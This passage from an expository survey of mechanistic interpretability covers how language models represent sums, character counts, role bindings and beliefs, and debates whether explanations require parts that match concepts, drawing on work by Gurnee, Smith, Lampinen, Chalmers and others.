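The researchers looked for neurons in layer 18 whose output lay largely in the subspace that carries the answer, and 28 of the layer's 14,336 neurons passed their threshold. Setting these 28 to zero cut accuracy on addition from 95% to 24%. Keeping them and setting the layer's other neurons to zero left accuracy at 86%. Most of the remaining errors involved two large numbers, perhaps because the threshold excluded neurons with long periods.

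Each of the 28 neurons has a period, and neurons with the same period write to the same circle. For "four hours after 18:00", the outputs of the period-5 neurons add up to an arrow that points to 2, the remainder when 22 is divided by 5.

In the questions about days, months and hours, more than half of the neurons handle the two inputs separately. A neuron's activation in this model is the product of two quantities. In one neuron with period 5, the first quantity responds when the starting hour is a multiple of five, and the second responds when the number of hours to add leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by five. The neuron is strongly active for six hours after 15:00, but other neurons must respond to other pairs of inputs whose sum has the same remainder.

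Only two neurons have a period of 2. One fires when the sum is odd, and the other fires only when both numbers being added are even. When the researchers set both neurons to zero, the model gave more probability to neighbouring answers of the wrong parity. Removing the first column of the table shrinks the lead of 22 over 23 from 2.94 to 0.94, which may explain this change.

The circles may not be the whole mechanism. The researchers could change the model's answers by moving the activity to the points for another sum, but only when they made the circles ten times larger than normal.

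*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* reports that features matching these neurons also appear in three public transcoders. These features make up most of those that write to the answer's subspace. Ablating their contributions cut accuracy on addition from 94.3% to 30.6%, and no other features had strong effects. Zeroing the 28 neurons themselves caused a similar drop, so the two methods seem to have found the same mechanism.

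### Counting characters in a line

To predict a line break in text with a fixed line width, a model has to work out how many characters the current line already contains, how wide the lines are, and whether the next word will fit. It has to do this from tokens, which don't come with character counts. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, does this.

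A linear probe could predict the number of characters so far very well from the activity after the first layer ($R^2 = 0.985$), but a single direction captures only part of how the model stores the count. When the researchers averaged the activity for each count from 1 to 150, the averages formed a twisting curve, and they needed six dimensions to capture 95% of the variance.

A straight line would be a poor way to store the count because no single neuron could pick out a middle value, as with "lukewarm". If the line bends enough, a flat boundary can cut off a short stretch of it, so a neuron can respond to counts of about 50 but not to 20 or 80. The curve is a compromise between a straight line and giving each of the 150 counts its own dimension, which would also work but would use far more dimensions.

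Ten dictionary features cover the curve. One is active from about 35 to 55 characters, the next from about 45 to 65, and the later ones have wider ranges. Usually two are active at once.

To test whether the model uses this curve, the researchers removed the activity in the curve's subspace. This had a large effect on predictions only when the next token was a line break. In a line with 42 characters, they also replaced the average activity for 42 with the average for other counts. Doing this within the six dimensions was enough to change whether the model broke the line.

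Attention heads compare the count with the line width, which lies on a curve of its own. In a simplified version, both curves are circles on which a count $c$ and a width $k$ have the angles $2\pi c/200$ and $2\pi k/200$. A head rotates the count forward by five characters and takes the dot product with the width:

$$\text{score} = \cos\frac{2\pi(k-c-5)}{200}$$

The score is highest when five characters remain, whatever the width. It is the same for three remaining characters as for seven, but a second head with an offset of 15 can separate the two cases because its score is higher for seven. The real model combines several heads with different offsets in this way.

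Finally, the model compares the space left with the length of the next word. It represents these two quantities in nearly perpendicular subspaces. If we plot one against the other, a straight line separates the words that fit from those that don't, so a single weighted sum is enough to determine whether to start a new line.

Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for similar features in layer 20 of Gemma 3 4B. They found eight transcoder features with a clean peak at some position in the line, and seven of them each closely followed the response of a single neuron. One of the seven matched its neuron only in its pattern of activity, not in its weights. The result shows that features which together trace out a curve can each correspond to one neuron, but it doesn't establish how Haiku's neurons behave.

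### Local and distributed descriptions of one mechanism

Single neurons can respond to particular positions even though the position is a point on a curve, because whether a code is local depends on which concepts we ask about. Plaut and McClelland pointed this out with letters and words. A feature active from 35 to 55 characters can match the concept "about 45 characters", while the exact count depends on several features.

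Suppose feature A peaks at 45 and feature B at 55, and each falls steadily to zero over ten characters. At 48 characters, A has an activation of 0.7 and B of 0.3, and anyone who knows both can recover the count:

$$0.7 \times 45 + 0.3 \times 55 = 48$$

The layer's activity is then 0.7 times A's direction plus 0.3 times B's, a point between the two. As the count rises, A's activation falls, B's increases, and the point moves along the curve. The feature activations and the point's location describe the same activity.

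In the addition task, one neuron is a reasonable analog of "the sum is odd", but no single neuron is an analog of "the sum is 22". A pattern over all the neurons represents that sum, or equivalently, a set of angles on several circles does. Human concept cells that each respond mainly to one person may also work together in this way.

Each description suits different purposes. If ten features represent the count and ten represent the line width, comparing the two could involve 100 pairs of features, whereas the geometric account needs one rotation per attention head. Gurnee and colleagues call the extra pieces a "complexity tax". But to use the geometric account, a researcher must guess which quantity to plot, which is easy for character counts and much harder for most concepts. The researchers found Haiku's features first, and say they made little progress when they tried to study the task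 without them.

Either description can also be wrong. A neuron that follows line position might also respond to unrelated things. A smooth curve through a few points can imply intermediate values that the model doesn't represent, as with the weekdays. The curve for character counts is better supported because the researchers measured 150 values along it.

### Who bit whom

"Dog bites man" and "man bites dog" contain the same three concepts. If a layer represents a sentence by adding up the directions for its concepts, both sentences produce the same activity. Even neurons that matched "dog", "bites" and "man" perfectly would not distinguish the sentences, because the network also has to represent whether the dog or the man did the biting. This is another form of the binding problem that Hinton and colleagues illustrated with two dots.

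Wattenberg and Viégas (2024), in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, survey the proposed solutions, most of which bind concepts to roles with matrices, tensors or references between tokens.

The simplest uses one matrix for each role. If $x$ is the biter and $y$ is the one bitten, the layer stores

$$r = Ax + By$$

Let "dog" be (1, 0) and "man" be (0, 1). Suppose $A$ writes to the first two of four coordinates and $B$ to the last two.

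| Sentence | Plain sum | With matrices |
|---|---|---|
| Dog bites man | (1, 1) | (1, 0, 0, 1) |
| Man bites dog | (1, 1) | (0, 1, 1, 0) |

Each matrix creates a slot. To check whether the dog did the biting, a later layer takes the dot product of $r$ with $A$ times the "dog" direction. The slots can share coordinates and overlap slightly, like concepts in superposition, because random rotations in a layer with many dimensions usually send a concept to nearly perpendicular directions. However, two slots double the number of directions the layer has to keep apart.

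A phrase with parts $c_1$ and $c_2$ has the representation $r = M_1c_1 + M_2c_2$, and applying the matrices repeatedly can represent a tree. In "the man saw the dog bite the cat", leaving out the verbs, the man contributes $M_1 v_{\text{man}}$, the dog $M_2M_1 v_{\text{dog}}$ and the cat $M_2M_2 v_{\text{cat}}$. Each position in the tree has its own product of matrices.

Tensor binding multiplies every coordinate of a concept's vector by every coordinate of its role's vector, which gives a table for each pair, and then adds the tables together. If the roles' vectors are perpendicular, a later step can recover each concept exactly. But binding two 1,000-coordinate vectors produces a table with a million entries.

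A transformer also doesn't have to pack the whole sentence into one vector, since it keeps a vector for each token. It can then represent a relation by how two tokens' vectors differ. In BERT, for example, distances between word vectors in a middle layer reflect how far apart the words are in the sentence's grammatical tree. In another proposal, the model gives each thing an arbitrary ID vector and attaches the same vector to whatever belongs with it. The ID vector stands for nothing in the text, so a search for parts that match concepts could miss it or find a direction that nobody can label.

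Binding could also make one concept look like several. If a model used the two matrices above, a sparse autoencoder would probably learn separate features for "dog" as the biter and "dog" as the one bitten. Wattenberg and Viégas call these echo features, and they might make a model harder to control. Suppose each token's vector also stores a transformed copy of the previous token's vector. A probe for toxic language might then learn the direction for "the previous word was toxic". That direction could predict toxic text well, but removing it might do little if the model relies mainly on the current word.

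It is less clear how far real models use any of these schemes. Attention resembles matrix binding, because each head multiplies other tokens' vectors by a matrix and adds the result to the current token's vector. But these matrices can pass on only part of each vector, and different heads are not guaranteed to write in nearly perpendicular directions. Wattenberg and Viégas therefore left open whether echo features arise in practice.

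In the later addition study, Feucht and colleagues could replace the starting month just before the MLP of layer 18 without changing the number of months to add, or the reverse, with over 95% accuracy. This is some evidence for two slots, but a month and a number of months are different kinds of concept, so the model might keep them apart without representing their roles. In plain addition, where both inputs are numbers, the accuracy was only about 60%. The model may not need to separate them, since 18 + 4 and 4 + 18 have the same answer.

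A better test would use a relation in which the same things can fill either role. If a model has a slot for the biter, replacing only that slot's activity for "dog bites man" with its activity for "cat bites man" should make the cat the biter and leave the man as the victim. The same slot should also hold the biter when the dog is the one bitten.

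## Does explanation need parts that match concepts?

Curves, shared subspaces and slots for roles make it harder to describe a network as a list of parts that each stand for one concept. How much this matters depends on whether an explanation has to be such a list. The argument that it does has three premises:

1. To explain a network is to name its parts and say what each one does.
2. People can say what a part does only if it matches a concept.
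3. In some basis, such as neurons, directions or dictionary features, the parts do match concepts.

If all three are true, the explanation of a network is a list of its labelled parts and their connections. Few researchers defend the whole argument explicitly, but some research plans depend on it. Lewis Smith (2024), in *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong*, gives the example of making a model safe by listing all its features and checking whether each one is dangerous. In a pessimistic version of the argument, explanation needs labelled parts but networks lack them, so people can't explain networks.

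### Populations, dynamics and the choice of unit

Sometimes a system's organisation explains more than a list of its parts. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* describes a 2016 experiment in which mice had to wait before making a movement. During the delay, activity in a motor area on both sides of the brain predicted the movement. When the experimenters briefly silenced the area on one side, its activity quickly returned to the earlier pattern, but when they silenced both sides, the activity did not recover by the end of the delay. This suggests that either side can maintain the plan, and that connections between them let one side restore the other.

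The coupling between the two sides explains the recovery. Knowing exactly which of these neurons stood for which movement wouldn't explain it, because both sides would have the same labels.

One could reply that the two sides are parts too, and that they maintain the plan. This saves the premise but makes it much weaker, since a "part" can now be half a brain area or a pattern that unfolds over time. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) uses a similarly broad account from the philosophy of science, in which a mechanism consists of entities and activities whose organisation produces the phenomenon. An explanation still has to mention parts, but they needn't be small, and it also has to describe what they do and how they are organised.

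*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* proposes treating the choice of parts as a hypothesis, because researchers tend to assume that a phenomenon is organised at whatever level their method gave good results. They should first specify what they want to explain, then test the levels next to the one they chose. If they find a selective neuron, they can check whether the other neurons are enough without it, and if they find a pattern over a population, they can check whether a few neurons are enough. In the prefrontal cortex, for example, researchers could still decode the details of a task from the population after excluding the neurons that were selective for those details.

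The paper cites evidence that the algorithm a circuit carries out can remain similar across training and model sizes while the components that carry it out change. An explanation of how language models in general do a task should therefore describe the algorithm, though repairing a particular model requires knowing its components.

The paper doesn't explain how to choose between two levels that both pass these tests, and it allows that several levels may capture different parts of a mechanism. So the hypothesis is best read as the claim that a certain unit is sufficient to explain a certain behaviour. That claim can be false, but even if it is true, other units may also explain the behaviour well.

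### Parts with a role but no everyday name

Suppose a program finds square roots by making a guess and improving it five times, with a counter that records how many rounds are left. The counter goes through the same values whatever number the user enters, so it doesn't correlate with any property of the input or the answer, and the inputs that "activate" it would have nothing in common. Yet anyone who reads the program can say exactly what the counter does.

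Smith uses a loop counter to illustrate how a direction in a network could play a simple role in a computation without standing for anything in the text the model reads. People could understand such a direction only by understanding the procedure it belongs to. The arbitrary ID vectors that a model might use to link words are another possible case.

The premise is false if a concept has to be a property of the input or the task. A defender of the argument can answer that "rounds left" is itself a concept, but counting every role that people can describe as a concept makes the premise almost true by definition. The choice of definition matters in practice because most automated descriptions start from the inputs that activate a unit, and this method can't identify a part like the counter.

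Even a part that does track the input may not have one fixed meaning. Smith studied how small language models handle relative clauses, such as "the athlete that the managers like". Some dictionary features seemed to track whether a noun was singular or plural. But the strongest activations of many of these features across the whole dataset suggested a more specific role. He concludes that a feature's meaning depends on its use, which can differ between circuits. So a single label for "neuron 12" may be wrong even if each of its uses has a good description.

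In 1988 Paul Smolensky gave a more radical reason to doubt that units match concepts. He argued that a network's units work at a "subconceptual" level, below the concepts people use to think about a task. On his view, a concept is a pattern over many units, and the system's exact laws apply to the units, not the concepts. In his example, subtracting the pattern for an empty cup from the pattern for a cup of coffee leaves things like a brown liquid, a burnt smell and contact between liquid and porcelain. The result depends on the cup, so it isn't a pure symbol for coffee. Coffee in a can would have a different pattern.

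Smolensky argued that explanations in terms of concepts are useful, but only as approximations. He compared them to Newtonian physics, which works well for large objects although quantum mechanics gives the exact laws. An exact explanation would consist of equations for units that may have no individual meaning.

Dictionary learning is a partial reply to Smolensky, because it looks for concepts in patterns of activity instead of single units. If "coffee" had the same direction in every context, a layer could still be described in terms of concepts even if its individual neurons didn't match any. But Smolensky expected the pattern to change with context, and the reply fails to the extent that it does. A dictionary might then contain features for "coffee in a cup" and "coffee in a can", but none for coffee in general.

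### The strong feature hypothesis

If any map from activity to concepts is allowed, almost any network has parts that match concepts, so the premise is interesting only if it restricts the map. Researchers usually restrict it to directions. Smith distinguishes a weak version of the resulting hypothesis, that networks represent some or many features as directions, from a strong version, that they represent all or nearly all features that way.

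He separates both from monosemanticity, the assumption that each direction has a meaning people can understand in isolation. A network could store everything as directions and still use many that nobody can interpret. Only the strong version and monosemanticity together imply that a large enough catalogue of features would completely describe a model.

Smith, who worked on interpretability at Google DeepMind when he wrote the essay, thinks the evidence for the weak version is good but objects that researchers treat it as evidence for the strong version. Finding many directions that match concepts doesn't show what else the network contains, especially if researchers look mainly for such directions.

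He also doubts that there is a definite list of simple concepts to find. For example, it is unclear whether "dog" is simple or a combination of breeds, and, if it is simple, whether "greyhound" is too. Suppose a model represents coloured shapes by adding one of three colour directions to one of three shape directions. Six features describe this representation fully, but a large dictionary may learn nine, one for each combination. The sparsity penalty favours the combined features for the same reason that it favours absorption. With five properties that each have ten values, 50 features would be enough, but a dictionary with one for each combination would need 100,000. The larger dictionary could label every input precisely while hiding the simple structure of the model's representation.

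His most important objection is that a network can have knowledge without a part that represents it. He takes this from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who called such representation "tacit". A chess program may need some internal picture of the board, but it also has to use that picture to choose a move. If using one representation always required consulting another, the process would never end. At some point, the program has to work in a way that produces the right moves without consulting a further representation.

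For example, a network could have a separate connection for each of the 336 moves a knight can make on an empty board. It would follow the rule for knights perfectly, but no neuron or direction would represent the rule. A researcher could still explain its behaviour by describing the pattern of connections.

Smith also considers AlphaZero, a chess program that combines a neural network with a search through possible moves. If AlphaZero prefers a move because a long search gave it a better average result, there may be no variable that represents the reason. This example is weaker evidence about language models, because AlphaZero's search is a separate procedure outside the network, and Smith would be surprised to find a literal tree search in a language model's weights. But the knight example needs no search, and large networks could hold many rules that exist only in their connections.

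Labelling a feature can also postpone an explanation. If a model recognises Arabic using an "Arabic" feature, we still want to know how the feature recognises Arabic. It might respond only to the alphabet, or also to grammar. One reasonable reply is that the feature's inputs are parts too, so we can explain each part by its inputs until we reach the text. But this makes the connections as important as the labels, and it works only if each step is intelligible.

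These objections don't refute the weak hypothesis, which is enough for many purposes. For example, finding one direction can be enough to show that a model represents a certain dangerous idea. Showing that the model never represents it would take a complete catalogue, which requires something close to the strong hypothesis to be true.

### Why simple concepts are easier to find

Researchers may find mostly simple concepts even in a network that uses complex ones just as much. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, tested this by training small networks to report two unrelated properties of a list of zeros and ones. The easy property was the value of one entry, $A$. The hard one was whether an odd number of four other entries were 1:

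$$f_{\text{easy}} = A, \qquad f_{\text{hard}} = (W + X + Y + Z) \bmod 2$$

The remaining entries were noise. Each property had its own output, so both mattered equally to the task. The networks learned to predict both perfectly on new inputs.

The researchers then examined the last hidden layer, which had 64 neurons. They measured how much of the variation in its activity each property explained. If $\phi$ is the activation vector with its average subtracted, and $W_f f$ is the best linear prediction of $\phi$ from the property $f$, this share is

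$$R^2_f = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \phi - W_f f\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \phi\rVert^2}$$

The table combines these results with figures from a later paper, *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025). Principal components are the directions along which the layer's activity varies most.

| | Easy property | Hard property |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on new inputs | 100% | 100% |
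| Share of variation explained | Over 50% | About 5% |
| Principal components the network needs to report it | No more than 2 | At least 4 |

The hard property did have its own direction. By pushing the activity along it, the researchers could reverse the network's answer about the hard property for every input without affecting its answer about the easy one. This took a smaller push than reversing the answer about the easy property. Both properties therefore had equally simple matches in the layer, but the hard property's match was much weaker and easier to overlook.

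Single neurons were misleading too. The network concentrated its information about the hard property in relatively few neurons, but most of those neurons responded more to the easy property. Suppose a neuron's activation is $3a + h$, where $a$ and $h$ record the easy and hard properties as 1 or −1. If both values are equally common and the properties are independent, the activation has a correlation of 0.95 with $a$ and 0.32 with $h$. Anyone who labeled the neuron only by its strongest correlation would call it a neuron for the easy property.

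Lampinen and colleagues point out that sparse autoencoders may have a similar bias, because their training rewards reproducing large variations. Suppose an input contains only one property, with strength $s$ along a direction of length 1. If a feature for it has activation $f$, the loss is $(s-f)^2 + \lambda f$, which is lowest at $f = s - \lambda/2$. When $s$ is below $\lambda/2$, the best activation is zero, so the loss is lowest if the autoencoder ignores the property. Variation grows with the square of strength, so a property with ten times the variation of another is only about 3.2 times as strong. With a suitable $\lambda$, training would keep the stronger property and drop the weaker one, regardless of their importance to the network.

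Part of the bias comes from the order of learning, since networks usually learn easy properties first. When the researchers trained a network on the hard property first, the gap narrowed but did not close. A network can also represent a hard property in more ways, because it can compute the property from different intermediate results, which spread the related activity over more directions. When the researchers trained the network on the hard property first and also counted activity related to any of the 16 combinations of its four inputs, the gap disappeared. Properties present in only 10% of the training data also had weaker representations than equally difficult ones present in half of it.

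The bias toward simple concepts isn't universal. In one series of experiments with pictures, ResNets represented shape most strongly, although colour was the easiest property to learn. In some small networks, a common combination of training methods slightly reversed the bias by the end of training. The safest conclusion is that the strength of a representation is a poor guide to its importance.

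Interventions alone can't correct this problem, because researchers usually intervene on parts they have already found by other methods. Lampinen and colleagues warn of a "streetlight effect", in which a field studies whatever produces a strong signal and neglects the rest. They think starting from a complete description of behaviour would help. In their experiment, someone who removed the easy direction would notice that the network could still output the hard property, and would know to keep looking. A complete description is much harder to produce for a language model, because nobody can list everything it does.

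They also give homomorphic encryption as an extreme example of a computation without readable parts. It lets a computer calculate with encrypted data without decrypting it, so every intermediate result is unreadable without the key. Such methods are too slow for many practical uses, which may be one reason to expect trained networks to use simpler formats. But the example shows that a system can compute with a concept without representing it in a way that a simple search could find.

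### Does each belief need its own part?

Philosophers have debated a related question about beliefs. In 1990, William Ramsey, Stephen Stich and Joseph Garon argued that if certain distributed networks accurately model human memory, people don't have beliefs as we ordinarily understand them.

They began with what they called propositional modularity: in everyday explanations, beliefs are separate states with definite contents, and one can cause an action while another does nothing. Suppose a butler says he spent the night at the village hotel and came back by the morning train. A detective believes that the hotel is closed and also that the train isn't running. Either belief could lead him to conclude that the butler is lying, and we assume there is a fact about which one did.

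Ramsey and his co-authors then trained a network with 16 input units, four hidden units and one output unit to judge whether 16 statements, such as "dogs have fur", were true. They trained a second network on the same statements plus one more. Each network stored everything it had learned in the same weights, and no unit or connection stood for a single statement. The two networks agreed on the 16 shared statements, but their weights had no obvious common part that could be the belief that dogs have fur. It also seemed to make no sense to ask which of a network's stored beliefs had caused a particular answer.

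Andy Clark replied that Ramsey and his co-authors had looked at too low a level. Even when a network's weights have no recognisable parts, statistical analysis can find clear groups in its hidden activity. Ramsey and his co-authors had anticipated an appeal to activity, and objected that patterns of activity come and go, whereas people keep their beliefs while asleep.

Smolensky replied in 1995 that a belief can be a precise property of all the weights together. For example, a simplified network might encode statement $p$ as $x_p$ and answer "true" when $w \cdot x_p > 0$, where $w$ is its weight vector. All the weight vectors that produce this answer lie on one side of a flat boundary, so two networks with very different weights can share the belief because both are on that side.

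This answers the complaint that such networks have nothing in common. It is less clear that it makes beliefs separate. To make the network more confident of $p$, we can add a multiple $c$ of $x_p$ to its weights. This changes the score of another statement $q$ by

$$c\,(x_p \cdot x_q)$$

If the two codes are perpendicular, we can change one belief without changing the other. If they have length 1 and a dot product of 0.5, as the codes for "dogs have fur" and "cats have fur" might, raising one score by 1 raises the other by 0.5. In this example, how separate two beliefs are depends on how much their codes overlap. But nothing in the example corresponds to the detective using one belief and not the other.

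Dennett rejected the demand for separate internal parts. In his view, we attribute beliefs to people because this lets us predict a pattern in their behaviour, and the pattern can be real whatever is inside their heads. If so, discoveries about networks could not show that people have no beliefs. But we may have to give up the idea that there is always a fact about which belief made the detective suspicious.

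Large language models also give us some reason to question the original example, whose network had only four hidden units and so had little room to store information separately. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, discusses 2022 work in which Meng and others traced GPT-J's answer that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris mainly to activity in certain middle layers. By altering a middle layer, researchers could make a model answer "Rome" instead and advise people who wanted to see the tower to fly there. However, the model didn't name the Eiffel Tower when asked about a tower in Rome. The change was more specific than Ramsey and his co-authors' example would suggest, but it didn't cleanly replace one belief with another.

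### What would count as finding a model's beliefs

Chalmers argues that matching parts to concepts isn't enough to understand a model, even if the matches are perfect. If the parts for "kill" and "humans" are both active, the model might be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Researchers also need to know the model's attitude to the proposition, since a model that believes a war has started is very different from one that has the goal of starting a war.

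He proposes a long-term aim called thought logging, in which a system would take the facts about a model's computation and produce a running list of its beliefs, goals and other attitudes. For a chess program, the log might record the goal of winning, a judgement that a certain queen move has an 80% chance of achieving it, and then the goal of making that move. The log couldn't be complete, because anyone who believes $p$ arguably also believes "$p$ or $q$" for every $q$, which would make a full list infinite. For the same reason, a finite network can't have a separate part for every belief.

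Chalmers draws on two kinds of condition from philosophical theories of mental content to decide what belongs in the log. Information conditions concern what a state correlates with, and use conditions concern what it does. They resemble Freiesleben's coactivation and functional role, but Chalmers applies them to whole propositions and attitudes. Most philosophers doubt that either kind is sufficient. Information conditions work better for perception and use conditions work better for abstract concepts, though use conditions often allow several interpretations.

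He finds that current methods each provide only part of what thought logging needs. Probes can test whether a network represents "there is a black tile on e4" in the board game Othello, and interventions can confirm that it uses this representation to choose moves. But researchers must choose each proposition beforehand and know when it is true. Sparse autoencoders can reveal concepts nobody was looking for, but they don't show how those concepts combine. A "sycophancy" feature may also describe how the model is behaving without the model representing sycophancy. Models' written reasoning is already in sentences, but it can be wrong about what produced the answer or leave it out.

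His most promising example is a 2024 method from Feng and others. It finds names and countries separately, then uses a "binding subspace" to match them, recovering propositions such as "Greg lives in Italy". No single part of the network has to match the whole proposition. Using the method requires knowing how the network combines the parts, and so far it works only for a narrow range of sentences.

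Williams and colleagues describe how similar standards changed the search for models' beliefs about what is true. Early probes could separate true statements from false ones, and one paper presented this as extracting a model's internal belief. Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann found that such probes often relied on properties that only correlated with truth in the training examples. They also argued that a state isn't a belief unless the system uses it. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark then built better datasets and showed that changing activity along the directions they found could make models treat false statements as true. Herrmann and Levinstein later proposed four requirements for belief: accuracy, coherence, uniformity across topics, and use. A representation can meet each requirement to some degree, so it can be more or less like a belief.

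Chalmers sets aside the dispute over whether AI systems have beliefs by allowing "generalized" attitudes that don't require a mind. Even a thermostat has a goal in this sense. He also holds that a system can have beliefs and desires that aren't basic parts of its design. If he is right, an explanation can use concepts without assigning each one to a part. We could learn that a model has a certain goal from its whole computation, just as we can say that a network follows the rule for knights without finding the rule in any neuron. But this makes the goal harder to detect or remove, because there may be no single place to look for it.

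### What a good explanation requires of its units

In two papers from 2025, Kola Ayonrinde and Louis Jaburi ask what makes an explanation good. They define mechanistic interpretability as the search for explanations that concern the model itself, refer to things that exist in it, trace causes step by step, and could turn out to be false. None of these conditions requires a unit to match an everyday concept. But they also think the field depends on "explanatory optimism", roughly the conjecture that people can understand the explanations networks contain. People might do that by learning new concepts, so the concepts we already have needn't limit what we can explain.

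Explanations can be judged by several virtues, including accuracy, simplicity, the ability to unify different facts, and being hard to vary. An explanation is hard to vary if changing its details would spoil it. This last virtue is a problem for some dictionary features, because dictionaries with very different features can reproduce a layer's activity about equally well. An explanation that uses one set of features is then too easy to replace with one that uses another, unless evidence from interventions or the weights supports it.

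Ayonrinde and Jaburi are especially hopeful about compact proofs, a method that Jason Gross and others introduced in 2024. Researchers use what they know about a network's mechanism to prove that it reaches at least a certain accuracy. They can always prove this by running the network on every input, so a shorter proof is evidence of understanding. For a network that adds two whole numbers from 0 to 99, checking every input takes 10,000 tests. If researchers can prove that the network's output depends only on the sum, 199 tests are enough. The sum is a familiar concept, but the proof would be just as short if the quantity had no name. By this standard, a unit is good if it lets researchers prove more about the network with less work.

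Williams and colleagues argue that a network has no single true decomposition. Biologists study cells, organs and whole ecosystems without treating one level as the real one. An activity treated as simple at one level, such as a neuron firing, has its own mechanism at a lower level. Williams and colleagues recommend judging a decomposition by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention. The best unit therefore depends on the purpose, but some choices are still better than others, because some units predict the effects of an intervention and others don't.

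The transcoder feature for "red" may be more useful than any neuron for finding the texts in which a model reads about the colour, but the neurons may be more useful for explaining how the layer computes its output.
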